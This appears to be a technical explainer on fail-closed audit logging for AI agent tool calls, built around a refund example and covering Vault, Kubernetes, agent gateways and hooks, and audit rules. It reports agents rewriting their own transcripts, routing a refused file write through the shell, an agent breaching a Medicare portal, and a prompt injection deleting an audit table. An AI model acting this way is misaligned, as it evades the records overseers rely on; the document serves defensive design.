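# Fail-closed audit logging for AI agent actions, and sinks that absorb replayed audit events

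## What an audit record of an agent's action is, and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The tools are ordinary software, such as a function that looks up an order, a shell that runs commands, or a web service that moves money. To use a tool, the model emits a short structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and gives its arguments. The software around the model then runs the tool and returns the result as text for the model's next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for any request from the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, so looking up an order and refunding it are both tool calls.

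The lookup and the refund differ in their effect, which is the change a tool call makes in the world. The refund moves money, while the lookup changes nothing that anyone would later dispute. A company that wants to control such effects puts a component called a gateway between the model and its tools. Every tool call passes through the gateway, which can allow or refuse the call and record it.

The gateway writes an audit record, a stored statement of who attempted or did what, on whose authority and with what result, kept as evidence. Suppose a support agent at an online shop refunds $120 on order 4417 through an outside payment service. A year later, an accountant unfamiliar with the agent should be able to learn from the record which agent asked for the refund, for whom it was working, under which rule the gateway allowed the call, and what the payment service answered. Surapani and colleagues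 list the fields this requires, including the task behind the call, the chain of people and programs that passed authority down to it, the inputs and outputs, and the policy decision with the rule that matched. A 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine adds the policy version and any human approval the action required, and argues that a policy layer should make and record the decision instead of leaving it to the model's reasoning. That seems right, since a model's explanation of why it was entitled to pay the $120 is not evidence of that entitlement.

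Most of the records that software already keeps about itself do not meet this standard. A debugging trace follows one run through its internal steps, with timings and intermediate values, so that a developer can find a fault. Developers often keep only a sample of traces and delete them after a few weeks, and a missing one rarely matters. Application logs, the lines a program writes about its own operation, come closer. Surapani and colleagues point out that in a conventional application, a reader can trace a logged change to an authenticated session, and from there to the person who logged in.

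That short chain tends to break when agents are involved. A clerk asks one agent for help, that agent hands part of the task to a second, and a small adapter program sends the refund. Each of them may present a valid credential while nothing in the logs connects the refund to the clerk. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the firm Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They qualify this with "if representative", but even a much higher figure would leave many refunds that can't be traced to a person from the logs.

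### Who writes the record

The agent's own transcript holds the user's messages, the model's output and the tool results in order, and the agent product saves it so that a session can resume later. It contains much of what an audit needs, but the agent under audit writes it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares present-day agents with operating systems, mechanism by mechanism, and finds that they differ sharply in who controls the audit trail. In an operating system, the kernel, the protected core that every program depends on, writes the trail and the program under audit cannot change it, whereas an agent's own tools can modify the files that hold its transcript.

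Li and colleagues tested this on three widely used coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Two of them rewrote their own transcripts when running in their most permissive mode. The third refused only because a filter happened to catch one form of shell command; nothing protected the file itself. When a session resumed, all three also accepted a correctly formatted forged entry and treated it as written by the user. The tests ran in containers, on fixed product versions and with a single model. They establish that the transcript can be changed, but Li and colleagues do not claim to have measured how often agents falsify it. An investigator who suspects an agent still cannot rely on the transcript as evidence, because the agent could have edited it.

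They ask instead for an append-only log of every tool call, kept outside the agent. Such a log accepts new entries, but no one can change or remove old ones. Logging every call is harder than it looks. In one of their experiments, Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the permitted folder, and in four of five runs the model then wrote the file through the shell. A gateway attached only to the file tool would have recorded the refused write but not the one that took place. Any gateway in the rest of the example therefore has to stand in front of all the agent's tools, an assumption someone must check in each deployment.

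Official guidance has begun to call for records of this quality. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which grew out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, companies and government institutes, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The report lists auditability as one of ten principles, meaning that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. It recommends that developers capture inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with the model's reasoning, and that deployers protect the logs against tampering and attach alerts to them. It does not address what should happen when the write to the log fails, which is the most difficult part of the engineering.

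An incident in Australia shows how late an agent's actions can come to light. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in the early hours of 19 June 2026 and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, and staff there first saw the message the following afternoon, twelve weeks after the breach. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister said the investigation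 would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

OpenAI's review found the access, so the runs had left some record of it. The delay came from nobody looking for weeks, then from slow notification, and on the Australian side from a failure to detect the access. Finding out what an agent did requires both a record and someone to read it. If these runs had left no record, no review could have recovered the event.

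### Two writes to two systems

For order 4417, the model emits a tool call for a $120 refund. The gateway checks the call against the shop's refund policy, allows it, and sends a request to the payment service. The payment service moves the money and replies. The gateway then sends the audit store an audit event, which is the audit record in transit, and the store confirms that it has the record. Any store or service that receives audit events is called a sink. Finally, the gateway returns the result to the model, which tells the customer that the money is on its way.

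Two of these steps make lasting changes. The payment service writes the refund to its own database, and the audit store writes the record to another. The two writes don't share a transaction, which is a group of changes that a database applies either all together or not at all. A transaction works because one database controls every change in the group. *When the action succeeds and the audit write doesn't* (2026), a guide from WorkOS, which sells an audit-log service, uses the simpler case of an application that deletes a document. If the documents and audit records are in the same database, the application can delete the document and insert the audit record in a single transaction, so neither change can happen without the other.

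The refund does not allow this, because the payment service belongs to another company and the shop cannot make a change in that company's database conditional on a row in its own. Moving the audit store into the shop's database helps only partly. The shop could then change the order's status to "refunded" and insert the audit record in one transaction, so that these two rows always agree, but they might still not match what happened to the money.

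Changing the order of the steps does not remove the problem either. Whether the gateway pays first or records first, it can crash between the two steps. If it sends both requests at the same time, either one can fail alone. As long as two systems apply a change independently, there is some moment when only one has applied it, and a crash, an outage or a lost message can make that mismatch permanent.

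### Gap, phantom, duplicate, unknown outcome

From this arrangement four failures follow. WorkOS describes three of them as the silent gap, the phantom event and the duplicate, and explains the timeout that lies behind the other one, the unknown outcome. In the refund example they look like this:

| Failure | Refunds paid on order 4417 | Records of a refund in the audit store |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | One | None |
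| Phantom | None | One |
| Duplicate | One | Two |
| Unknown outcome | One or none, and nobody can yet say which | Any definite statement would be a guess |

The gap can occur when a refund is paid before it is recorded. The payment service sends $120 to the customer, and then the gateway crashes, or the audit store is down or rejects the event because too many arrived at once. The money has gone and no record exists. The payment service's own books still show $120 leaving the shop's account, so comparing the audit log with this independent evidence can reveal that a record is missing. But the books don't show which agent asked for the refund, for whom, or under which rule. A programmer may also forget to record one kind of action, or a tool call may bypass the gateway. In those cases the record is missing every time, even when every component is working as built.

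If the gateway writes the record before the action happens, it can create a phantom record. For example, it might write "refunded $120 on order 4417" before the payment service declines the request, perhaps because the original card has expired. The audit store would then hold a false statement, whereas a record that the gateway was about to attempt a refund would have remained true. An agent can also cause a phantom record without a crash or a declined payment. Li and colleagues note that an agent can claim to have run a command that it never ran, and they describe such an operation as claimed but not performed. A gateway that copied its records from the model's account of events would turn that claim into an audit record.

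WorkOS considers a phantom worse than a gap because the log exists to serve as evidence people can trust. One false record does give a lawyer reason to doubt the true ones, but the refund example makes the ranking less obvious. If the log contains a phantom, a support worker tells the customer that the money has gone out, and the customer, who has not received it, complains. If the log has a gap, the next agent to open the order sees no refund and may pay a second $120, and a customer who has been paid twice has less reason to report the error.

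Duplicate records arise from trying to prevent missing ones. The gateway sends its audit event, the audit store saves it, and the confirmation gets lost on the way back. The gateway can't distinguish this from an event that never arrived, so it has to send the event again to make sure it is recorded. The audit store now holds two records of one $120 refund, and an accountant who adds up the day's refunds counts $240. A correct log would also contain two records if the agent had refunded the order twice, so unless the records carry something that identifies them as copies, no one can tell from the log alone which happened. Any scheme that resends events to avoid losing them will have this problem.

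The unknown outcome comes from the same loss of a reply, this time on the payment side. The gateway requests the refund and receives no reply within thirty seconds. The request may never have reached the payment service, or the service may have paid and its reply been lost. Nothing at the gateway distinguishes the two cases. If the gateway records a success, the record might be a phantom, and if it writes nothing, there might be a gap. Retrying is riskier than it was with the audit event, because a second audit event adds an extra row, while a second refund may cost another $120. The gateway can truthfully record that it sent the request and that the result is unknown, but many audit formats allow only "success" or "failure".

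### Why a gap is hard to see

Most monitoring compares a number with its expected value. If a server stops reporting how many requests it handles each minute, the line on the graph drops and someone gets a call. WorkOS points out that a lost audit event produces no such signal. A log missing the refund on order 4417 looks just like the log of a day when nobody refunded that order. If the audit store went down for a whole afternoon, someone might notice the gap, at least in a busy shop, but nobody will notice a single timeout among several thousand events. The other failures leave evidence that someone can investigate: a duplicate row, a record that conflicts with the payment service's books, or a request still waiting for its answer. A missing event usually stays hidden until someone asks about the refund, which may be months later.

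Ordinary error handling can make the problem worse. Few developers want a customer's refund to fail because a logging service is slow, so they wrap the audit write in code that catches any error, prints a warning and carries on. The refund then goes through without an audit record, and the warning goes into an application log that hardly anyone reads. WorkOS calls this a deliberate silent-drop path, and thinks the instinct behind it is sound for most events but the execution is wrong. Developers who write such a handler are treating the action as more important than its record, usually without noticing. A fail-closed gateway does the opposite and blocks the action when it cannot write the record.

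## Fail-closed: blocking the action when the record cannot be written

A gateway is fail-closed for a type of action if it passes on a tool call only after the audit store confirms that it has a record of that call. If no confirmation arrives, for whatever reason, the action does not run. A fail-open gateway also tries to write the record, but passes the call on whether or not the write succeeds. The absence of an error does not count as confirmation. For example, a gateway that puts the record in a memory buffer, sees no error and pays a refund is fail-open, because the buffer's contents may never reach the store. How durably the store must hold a record before confirming it is a separate question.

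The gateway therefore has to write a record before the action. Order 4417 has not been refunded at that point, so this first record, called an intent record, can state only that the gateway is about to request a $120 refund and under which policy decision. The result goes into a second record after the payment. If that second write fails, it is too late to block the refund.

Engineers also use "fail closed" for a gateway that refuses a call when its policy engine crashes or when no rule covers the call. This prevents unauthorised actions, but the same gateway may still pay an authorised refund while the audit store is down. WorkOS advises developers to treat every failed audit write as an error and to attach enough context to replay it. This is good advice for any gateway, but an alert does not block the action, and it reaches someone only after the refund has been paid.

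A gateway that waits without limit for a silent audit store is harder to classify. It never pays an unrecorded refund, so it meets the definition. It also never answers. The agent has nothing to tell the customer, and every waiting call holds memory and a connection, until the gateway can no longer serve calls that have nothing to do with refunds. A deadline turns this wait into a refusal. With the deadline included, the gateway's procedure for the refund looks like this:

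1. The gateway receives the tool call and checks it against the policy. If the policy forbids the call, or the check cannot finish, the gateway refuses.
2. It composes an intent record with a unique identifier, the agent, the person the agent works for, the arguments and the rule that allowed the call.
3. It sends the record to the audit store and starts a timer of, say, two seconds.
4. If the store confirms in time, the gateway sends the refund request to the payment service.
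5. If the store returns an error or the timer runs out, the gateway closes this attempt, so that a late confirmation cannot start it, and sends nothing to the payment service.
6. It then returns a refusal to the agent and raises an alert. The refusal states that no refund took place, that the audit store was the cause and not the policy, and when the agent may try again.

When the timer runs out, the store may have already saved the record but not yet confirmed it. In that case, the log holds an intent record for a refund that never went out. This record is not a phantom, because it records only an intention.

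The text of the refusal matters because the model uses it to decide what to do next. An agent that learns only that an error occurred may try to reach the same goal another way, as Gemini CLI did in Li and colleagues' experiments when it used the shell instead.

### Vault: no record, no response

HashiCorp Vault is a server that stores passwords, encryption keys and certificates and gives them to authorized programs. Almost every operation on it passes through a single audited interface, like the one the refund example had to assume. Vault writes each request and response to one or more audit devices, which can be files, network sockets or the system log, and gives the two entries a common identifier so that a reader can pair them. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault does not respond to a request that none of its enabled devices can record, because ignoring audit failures "opens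 an avenue for attack".

The rule has exceptions. A new Vault server has no audit device, so it processes requests without recording them until an administrator enables one. A few operations also bypass the audit system, including health checks, unsealing, and sealing, which locks the whole server. HashiCorp gives no reason for exempting these operations, but exempting sealing lets an operator lock a Vault whose audit disk is full.

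Vault handles an audit device's failure differently depending on whether the write returns an error or never completes. If the write returns an error (a non-blocking failure), Vault carries on as long as another device records the request. If the write never completes (a blocking failure), every request hangs until the stuck device can write again, even if another device is working. Blocking failures are unlikely on a local disk but possible with a device across a network. A second device therefore protects against errors but is also another device that can hang. The timer in step 3 is meant to prevent these hangs.

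A newer tutorial, HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices*, covers the ordinary causes. In one example, a 390-megabyte partition for the audit file has filled up. In another, the log collector has stopped listening on its socket. HashiCorp describes both as blocked devices, although the tutorial's log lines show writes that returned errors. With a single device, the distinction hardly matters because Vault stops serving requests either way.

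The third cause is an audit entry too long for the system log to accept, which can happen when a request lists a large number of certificates. The audit device still works and records every smaller request, but it can never record this one. HashiCorp offers a setting that replaces such a list with a count of its entries. An agent's gateway could have the same problem when a tool call includes a whole file as its argument, and it might then record the file's length and a fingerprint of its contents instead.

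An administrator cannot unblock Vault by enabling a second audit device, because enabling a device is a request that a blocked Vault cannot serve. The second device must already be enabled when the first one fails. HashiCorp also suggests an alert on the log line that appears when no audit backend has succeeded.

Most of HashiCorp's sample errors concern the response, and this limits how far an agent's gateway can copy Vault. By the time Vault fails to record a response, it has already done the work, such as issuing a certificate, and can only withhold the answer. That is mostly enough for a store of secrets, because the secret stays on the server. But an agent's gateway can't stop a payment by withholding the payment service's reply.

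In *Audit device throwing errors*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, the user glisav reports that Vault versions 1.15.6 and 1.16.0 did not behave as documented and kept answering requests even though the counters for failed audit writes were above one for both requests and responses. The only device mentioned was a file device that wrote to standard output, where a separate logging system collected the entries. Another user suggested that the cause was a full disk, rate limits in the system log, or a maximum message size. However, glisav had ruled out the disk, and the other two suggestions apply to a kind of device that was not in use. A third person had the same problem, and the thread ends without identifying a cause.

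The report does not establish that Vault let unrecorded requests through. Counters above one would also appear if Vault had refused a few requests and answered the rest, and nobody in the thread checked what happened to the requests whose audit entries failed. But the report is still a good reason to test the behaviour instead of trusting the manual. A team can stop the audit store in a test environment, ask the agent for a refund, and see whether the gateway refuses.

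### Kubernetes: blocking is not the same as failing closed

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a cluster of machines, lets the administrator choose whether to block a request when its audit event cannot be written. Its API server receives every request to change the cluster and can produce an audit event when the request arrives (RequestReceived), when the response begins, when the response is complete, and when the server panics. The events go to a log file, to a webhook (a web address that accepts them), or to both. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes three modes for each destination.

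| Mode | When the server writes the event | If the write fails | Default for |
|---|---|---|---|
| batch | Later, from a buffer | The request is unaffected | Webhook |
| blocking | Before it responds | The server ignores the error | Log file |
| blocking-strict | Before it responds | The request fails, if the failure came at RequestReceived | Neither |

In blocking mode, the middle row, the server waits for the write attempt to end but does not require it to succeed, so the mode is not fail-closed, despite its name. In Debian's *audit.go*, the Kubernetes source file as Debian distributes it, blocking mode wraps the audit backend in `ignoreErrorsBackend`, which passes the events on and then reports success even if the write fails. Blocking-strict mode omits this wrapper, so a failed write can stop the request. Both defaults are therefore fail-open.

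Batch mode can also lose events without any write returning an error. The webhook's buffer holds 10,000 events by default, and the server drops any events that overflow it. In Kubernetes's sizing example, 100 requests a second produce about 200 events a second. At that rate, the default buffer would fill about 50 seconds after the webhook stopped accepting events, and the cluster would then keep accepting changes without recording who made them.

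Even blocking-strict acts only on the first stage, RequestReceived. By the time the server tries to record that a response is complete, the change has already taken place, and failing the request would not undo it. The sample audit policy in the documentation skips RequestReceived events to save space, since a later event for the same request carries more detail. If an administrator copies that policy and then turns on blocking-strict, the server accepts both settings but is left fail-open, because the policy removes the only event whose failure could stop a request.

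### Agent gateways and pre-tool hooks

Products built for agents use the term "fail-closed" freely, so it helps to check which failure triggers the block in each one. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) presents a gateway that intercepts tool calls, scans their arguments for signs of attack, and then allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. The gateway signs its records and links them so that later changes can be detected. Yuan, Su and Zhao tested it on 48 attacks they had assembled and 500 harmless calls. It blocked all the attacks, wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

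The paper's fail-closed policy applies to calls whose arguments nest so deeply that the scanner has to cut them short, which the gateway treats as suspicious. Yuan and colleagues do not describe what happens when the gateway allows a call and then cannot write its record. The steps they list under the 8.3 milliseconds do not include an audit write, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how much time a confirmed write would add.

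AegisAgent, a separate open-source project with a similar name, has a *Fail-closed behavior guide* that lists component failures and the gateway's response to each. If the internal queue for security events is full, the gateway denies any action that is high-risk or changes something, giving "audit writer unavailable" as the reason, but still allows low-risk reads. If the gateway cannot write the decision and its audit record to the database, it returns a server error, and the agent-side library treats every such error as a denial. In that case the gateway also reports itself as unhealthy, so that the surrounding infrastructure sends new calls to another copy. If the library cannot reach the gateway, it denies the call itself.

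This is close to the six steps above, but it has some unresolved problems. The first check tests whether an in-memory queue has room, but a record in that queue has not yet been stored, so the protection comes from the database write. AegisAgent says low-risk reads can continue during an outage, yet according to its own table, a failed database write stops them too. It also claims a test for every row, but none of the tests it lists by name covers either of the audit failures.

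In Solace Agent Mesh, a framework for connecting agents to each other and to tools, permission checks don't depend on audit logging. Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* explains that audit logging is on by default and that an operator can switch it off for any component. The permission checks then keep working, but the component sends every audit record to a logger that discards it. For example, an agent with the right to issue refunds can still issue them, but they won't appear in the audit log.

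Even with audit logging on, Solace has no way to block a tool call when its record cannot be written. It records a tool's execution after the tool has returned. All records go to the process's ordinary log output, and the operator's own collector moves them to a store, so the runtime gets no confirmation that a record arrived. Solace does log the decision to allow a tool call beforehand, but at the "debug" level, which many production systems filter out. The records also omit the tool's arguments, to keep personal data out of the log. For order 4417, they would show that an agent had called the refund tool for a certain user, but not the order number or the $120.

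Many developers will put their audit write somewhere simpler, in a pre-tool hook. A hook is a script that a coding agent runs at a fixed point in its work, and a pre-tool hook runs before a tool call and can refuse it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, if the script crashes, is missing or times out, the call by default goes through the normal permission checks as if the hook had returned no decision. Exit code 2 blocks the call, but exit code 1, which Unix programs conventionally use to signal failure, does not. A script that writes an audit record and exits with 1 when the write fails is therefore fail-open, which is probably not what its author intended.

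Since version 2.1.295, a developer can set `onFailure` to "block" on hooks that run a command or contact a web address, so that a crash, a timeout or unreadable output stops the call. Even without this setting, some failing hooks block the call on Windows machines that lack Git Bash, and a hook written as a callback in Anthropic's Agent SDK blocks the call when it times out. Hooks that run in the background ignore the setting.

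Cursor's *Hooks* describes the same arrangement for the Cursor editor. A failed hook lets the action proceed unless the developer has set `failClosed`, which is off by default. GitHub's reference for Copilot CLI, as of about May 2026, offered no such setting. The program logged hook failures and timeouts but never let them block the agent. In all of these products, a developer can write a hook that refuses a call when the audit store is down. If a bug makes the hook itself fail, whether the call is still blocked depends on the product and on a setting the developer has to know about.

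The defaults are understandable, because a hook that blocks on failure can stop all work. In *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, a user had set `failClosed` on the hook that runs before shell commands. When Cursor failed to start the hook, the agent lost its shell, even though nothing was wrong with the commands or the user's script. The shell often came back minutes later without a reload.

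### The argument for blocking

The case for fail-closed logging usually runs as follows:

1. Nobody can account for an action that left no record.
2. If actions still run when the audit write fails, anyone who wants to act unseen has a reason to make it fail.
3. Therefore the gateway should block any action that it cannot record.

The conclusion follows only if an action nobody can account for is worse than one that happens late or not at all. Most of the disagreement is about this unstated premise, but the two stated premises also need some care.

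The first claim is slightly too strong, since the payment service's books would still show an unrecorded refund, though not who was responsible for it. Other actions leave less evidence, and an agent that deletes a file from a shared folder may leave nothing to compare with the log.

The second premise seems right, and agents make it more pressing. Yuan and colleagues open their paper with an agent that is asked to summarise customer feedback, reads a hidden instruction in the text, and issues a database command to delete a table named `audit_log`. An attacker can also disable logging less directly in a fail-open system, by flooding the buffer, filling the disk, or making a request whose record is too large to store. Everything afterwards goes unrecorded, and the gap in the log looks like a period of inactivity.

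With blocking, an attacker can no longer fill the disk to act without a record, but a full disk now stops every refund in the shop. How hard this attack is depends mostly on how large a record the attacker can trigger. AEGIS limits each agent to 100 requests a minute. At two kilobytes a record, one agent at that limit would need more than 32 hours to fill the 390-megabyte partition in HashiCorp's example. If each call carries a 100-kilobyte argument and the gateway records it in full, the partition fills in about 39 minutes. An agent stuck in a loop could also fill it without an attacker. Limits on record size therefore matter at least as much as limits on the number of calls, and the agent's own tools should not be able to write to the audit disk.

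An outage is still usually better for the defender than unrecorded actions, because people notice an outage. A shop whose refunds have all stopped will find the full disk within the hour. But an attacker who only wants to do damage benefits from a fail-closed system, and at a hospital or power company the outage may do more harm than the missing records.

Blocking an action when its record cannot be written assumes that delay does little harm. This is plausible for a refund, since a customer who waits until the afternoon has lost little, but it is false for other actions. If a security agent tries to revoke a stolen password while the audit store is down, and the gateway blocks the revocation, the thief keeps access, which defeats the purpose of the log. The same problem arises when an agent needs to stop a runaway job or close a valve. A block can also interrupt an agent halfway through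 a task. For example, an agent that has told the warehouse to ship the wrong item may be unable to cancel the order, because the cancellation is also a tool call.

The usual approach is to set different rules for different types of action. WorkOS recommends that a failed audit write should not stop the user's action for the large majority of events, but that the small set for which the law requires a record should fail closed. It advises writing down that list before an incident occurs. AegisAgent distinguishes actions that change something or carry high risk from harmless reads. When the record cannot be written, the shop could allow order lookups, block refunds, and allow password revocations if they are noted in a local file.

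Dividing calls into reads and writes is convenient, but it misses reads that cause harm. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal caused harm by retrieving data, and a gateway that allows every read during an outage would have no record of such an access. Reads of personal or confidential data should therefore be blocked during an outage, as refunds are. The gateway also has to classify calls itself. AEGIS, for example, gives a call's content more weight than the tool's name and does not rely on the client's labels alone, so a dangerous call cannot pass just because its name or label makes it look harmless.

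A company needs an emergency procedure for any actions that remain blocked. A named person, not the agent, allows certain actions for a limited time and records each one somewhere that does not depend on the failed store. The procedure must also avoid the blocked component. An administrator cannot repair a blocked Vault through its own interface, for example. The list of permitted actions should be short, because if a full audit disk reliably leads someone to allow everything to run unrecorded, the attacker from the second premise still gets what he wanted.

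### What a second sink buys

Another way to limit the loss of availability is to send each record to more than one sink. Suppose a sink is available 99.9% of the time, so the probability that it is down is *u* = 0.001. A gateway that depends on that one sink must block calls for up to 0.001 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 8.76 hours, in addition to any outages of its own. If agents make 2,000 recorded calls a day, spread evenly, the gateway refuses up to about 730 calls a year.

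If the gateway needs only one of two sinks, it blocks actions only when both are down. If the sinks fail independently, the probability of this is *u*² = 0.000001, or about 32 seconds a year, and the shop can expect less than one refused call a year. If the gateway needs both sinks, it blocks actions when at least one is down. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − *u*)², almost exactly 2*u*, so the blocked time is double that of a single sink, at 17.5 hours a year.

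| Arrangement | Blocked time per year |
|---|---|
| One sink | 8.8 hours |
| Two sinks, both required | 17.5 hours |
| Two sinks, either sufficient, independent failures | 32 seconds |
| The same, but 5% of each sink's downtime is shared | 27 minutes |
| The same as the 32-second case, but a tenth of downtime consists of hangs that stop every request | 1¾ hours |

The last two rows show how easily the 32 seconds can grow. Two sinks in one data centre share a network and a power supply, and two sinks with the same size limit will reject the same oversized record. If only a twentieth of the downtime has a common cause, that shared downtime accounts for nearly all of the 27 minutes. The final row is Vault's situation, in which one hanging device blocks every request. A gateway with a deadline on each sink avoids most of that loss, but adds a short delay to each call while one sink is not responding.

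During the nearly nine hours a year when one sink is down, only the other records events, so neither sink alone holds the full trail. HashiCorp tells administrators to use the union of the logs from all their audit devices. Someone then has to merge two logs that contain mostly the same events, counting each event only once.

### What official rules require

The closest thing to an official rule on failed audit writes is control AU-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, revision 5), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that underlies the security programmes of US federal agencies. When audit logging fails, AU-5 requires the organisation to alert named people or roles within a time that it sets, and to take additional actions that it chooses. NIST's examples include shutting the system down, overwriting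 the oldest records and ceasing to produce new ones. A fail-closed gateway and a fail-open one can therefore both satisfy AU-5, provided that the alert goes out.

Blocking appears in an optional shutdown enhancement, AU-5(4). It calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a degraded mode with limited functions when audit logging fails in ways the organisation has defined, unless an alternative means of audit logging exists. A gateway that refuses refunds but still looks up orders would fit the degraded mode, and a working second sink would fit the exception. NIST includes the basic control in its baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but none of them includes the shutdown enhancement, so an agency has to add it.

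Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check its operation. For remote biometric identification, it also prescribes minimum contents, such as the period of each use. The article requires the ability to log but does not specify what a system should do when a record cannot be written, so a provider could comply with a fail-open design. AegisAgent cites Article 14 as part of its rationale for blocking, but that article covers human oversight and does not require a system to stop when its log fails either.

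The duty is also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An agent that refunds online orders would probably fall into neither group, so the shop would decide for itself whether to hold the refund for order 4417 until its record is written.

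## Recording before and after the action, and handling an unknown outcome

The gateway needs to write one record before the payment and another after it. Even after the refund for order 4417 has gone through, its intent record shows only that the gateway was about to request $120, not whether the customer received it. An accountant who counted intent records as refunds would include every declined refund. If the gateway wrote only one record, after the payment, that record would show the result, but a failure to write it could no longer stop the payment.

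The later record, called the outcome record, contains the action's result. It also repeats the intent record's identifier so that a reader can pair the two, as Vault does with its request and response entries.

Without that identifier, the entries from before and after a call can be hard to match. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent systems, includes an audit trail that records an entry before each call, after it, and after an error. In its sample code, the pre-call entry holds the time, the session and the function's name. The error entry holds the function's name and the error text and leaves the other fields at their default values. If an agent calls the refund tool twice in one session and one call fails, a reader can't tell from these entries which call it was.

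*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a broker that stands between a coding agent and its machine. A failed write of the authorization record prevents execution, but a failed write of the final record cannot undo an effect that has already happened.

A gateway that cannot store an outcome record should keep the record on its own disk and retry, and it can refuse new refunds in the meantime. It should still give the agent the true result, because an agent that gets no response about a completed refund may well request another. Vault, by contrast, withholds its response in this situation. Reversing the payment would not help, because the reversal is another action whose records would have to go to the same failing store.

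### The states of a tool call

Between the model's request and the final record, the refund passes through several states:

| State | What has happened | Record in the audit store |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The model has emitted the tool call | None yet |
| Authorised | The gateway has allowed the call, and the store has confirmed the intent record | Intent |
| Sent | The request has left for the payment service | Intent |
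| Succeeded | The payment service has confirmed the refund | Intent and outcome |
| Failed | The payment service has stated that it did not pay and will not | Intent and outcome |
| Unknown | The gateway has stopped waiting, or has restarted, without a definite answer | Intent, and an outcome marked "unknown" |

A call that the policy forbids stays "proposed", and the gateway records the refusal. Of the three final states, only "unknown" can change. If evidence turns up later, the gateway adds another outcome record that refers to the same intent. It does not edit the old record, which was accurate given the evidence available at the time.

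A gateway should record a payment as "failed" only when the error rules out that the payment happened, as a declined card or a rejected argument does. A timeout does not rule it out, and neither does a general server error, because a server can complete the payment and then crash while preparing its reply. If the gateway records every error as "failed", it will sometimes record that no refund took place when the customer has the money.

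No record marks the step from "authorised" to "sent". The gateway could write one just before sending the request, but that record would add nothing to the intent record. If it waited until just after sending, it could crash before writing the record.

A crash can come at any point in this sequence. Assuming that the audit store keeps whatever it has saved, these are the possibilities:

| When the gateway crashes | Surviving records | The refund |
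|---|---|---|
| Before the store saves the intent record | None | Not paid |
| After that, but before the gateway sends the request | Intent | Not paid |
| While the request is on its way | Intent | Paid later, or never |
| After the payment service pays, but before its reply arrives | Intent | Paid |
| After the reply arrives, but before the store saves the outcome record | Intent | Paid or declined |
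| After the store saves the outcome record, but before the agent gets its answer | Intent and outcome | As recorded |

Four of the six crashes leave only an intent record. It proves that the gateway had allowed the refund and was ready to request it, but not that the request went out or that anybody was paid. When the gateway restarts, it should therefore mark each such refund as unknown, but only if it started the attempt itself, because when several copies of the gateway are running, an open intent may belong to a call that another copy is still handling.

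This is still much better than a log written only after the action, in which the same four crashes would leave no record. An intent record leaves an open item that someone can look up in the payment service's records. There should also be few open items. At the earlier example's 2,000 calls a day, spread evenly, a new call starts about every 43 seconds, so a crash would usually leave one open intent or none.

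The absence of any records proves that this agent made no refund only if every path to the payment service runs through the gateway and the gateway waits for confirmation. In the last row of the table, the records are complete, but the agent never got its answer. It may ask for the refund again when its session resumes. The gateway has to recognise the new request as a repeat of the old one so that it can return the stored result instead of paying twice.

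### A log of decisions only

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that places a mandatory checkpoint between an agent and its tools. It first converts each proposed action into a standard form, so that different wordings of the same deployment or refund look identical. It then evaluates that form against the policy and the current state of the system, and returns permit, defer or deny. The tool runs the action only if it receives a signed permit.

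Each decision produces one record containing a sequence number, a fingerprint of the action, the policy version, a fingerprint of the system's state, the decision, the time, and a link to the previous record. Tool calls and their effects are left out by design. Fatmi argues that a list of effects cannot show why they were allowed, because a refund looks the same in an ordinary log whether a rule permitted it, no rule existed, a person approved it, or enforcement failed.

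That argument is sound, and it supports putting the policy decision in the intent record. A Faramesh log can show that the gateway permitted the $120 refund, which policy version it applied, and where the decision came in the order of decisions. An auditor can also re-evaluate old actions under a stricter policy without running them again, but only if someone has kept the actions, policies and states behind the fingerprints, since a fingerprint alone does not reveal that the amount was $120.

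The log does not show whether the customer got the money. Fatmi acknowledges that it does not prove that downstream systems complied. A permit followed by a crash looks the same in the log as a permit followed by a payment, so an investigator needs other records to tell them apart.

Faramesh guards against running one action twice. In a test on a single workstation, Fatmi sent a million copies of a request through 64 concurrent workers, and none caused a second execution. This shows that the workers shared one lock correctly, but it does not cover a payment service that pays and whose reply is then lost. The lock also depends on the action's content, so unless the policy allows repeats, it would block a second identical refund that the customer was owed.

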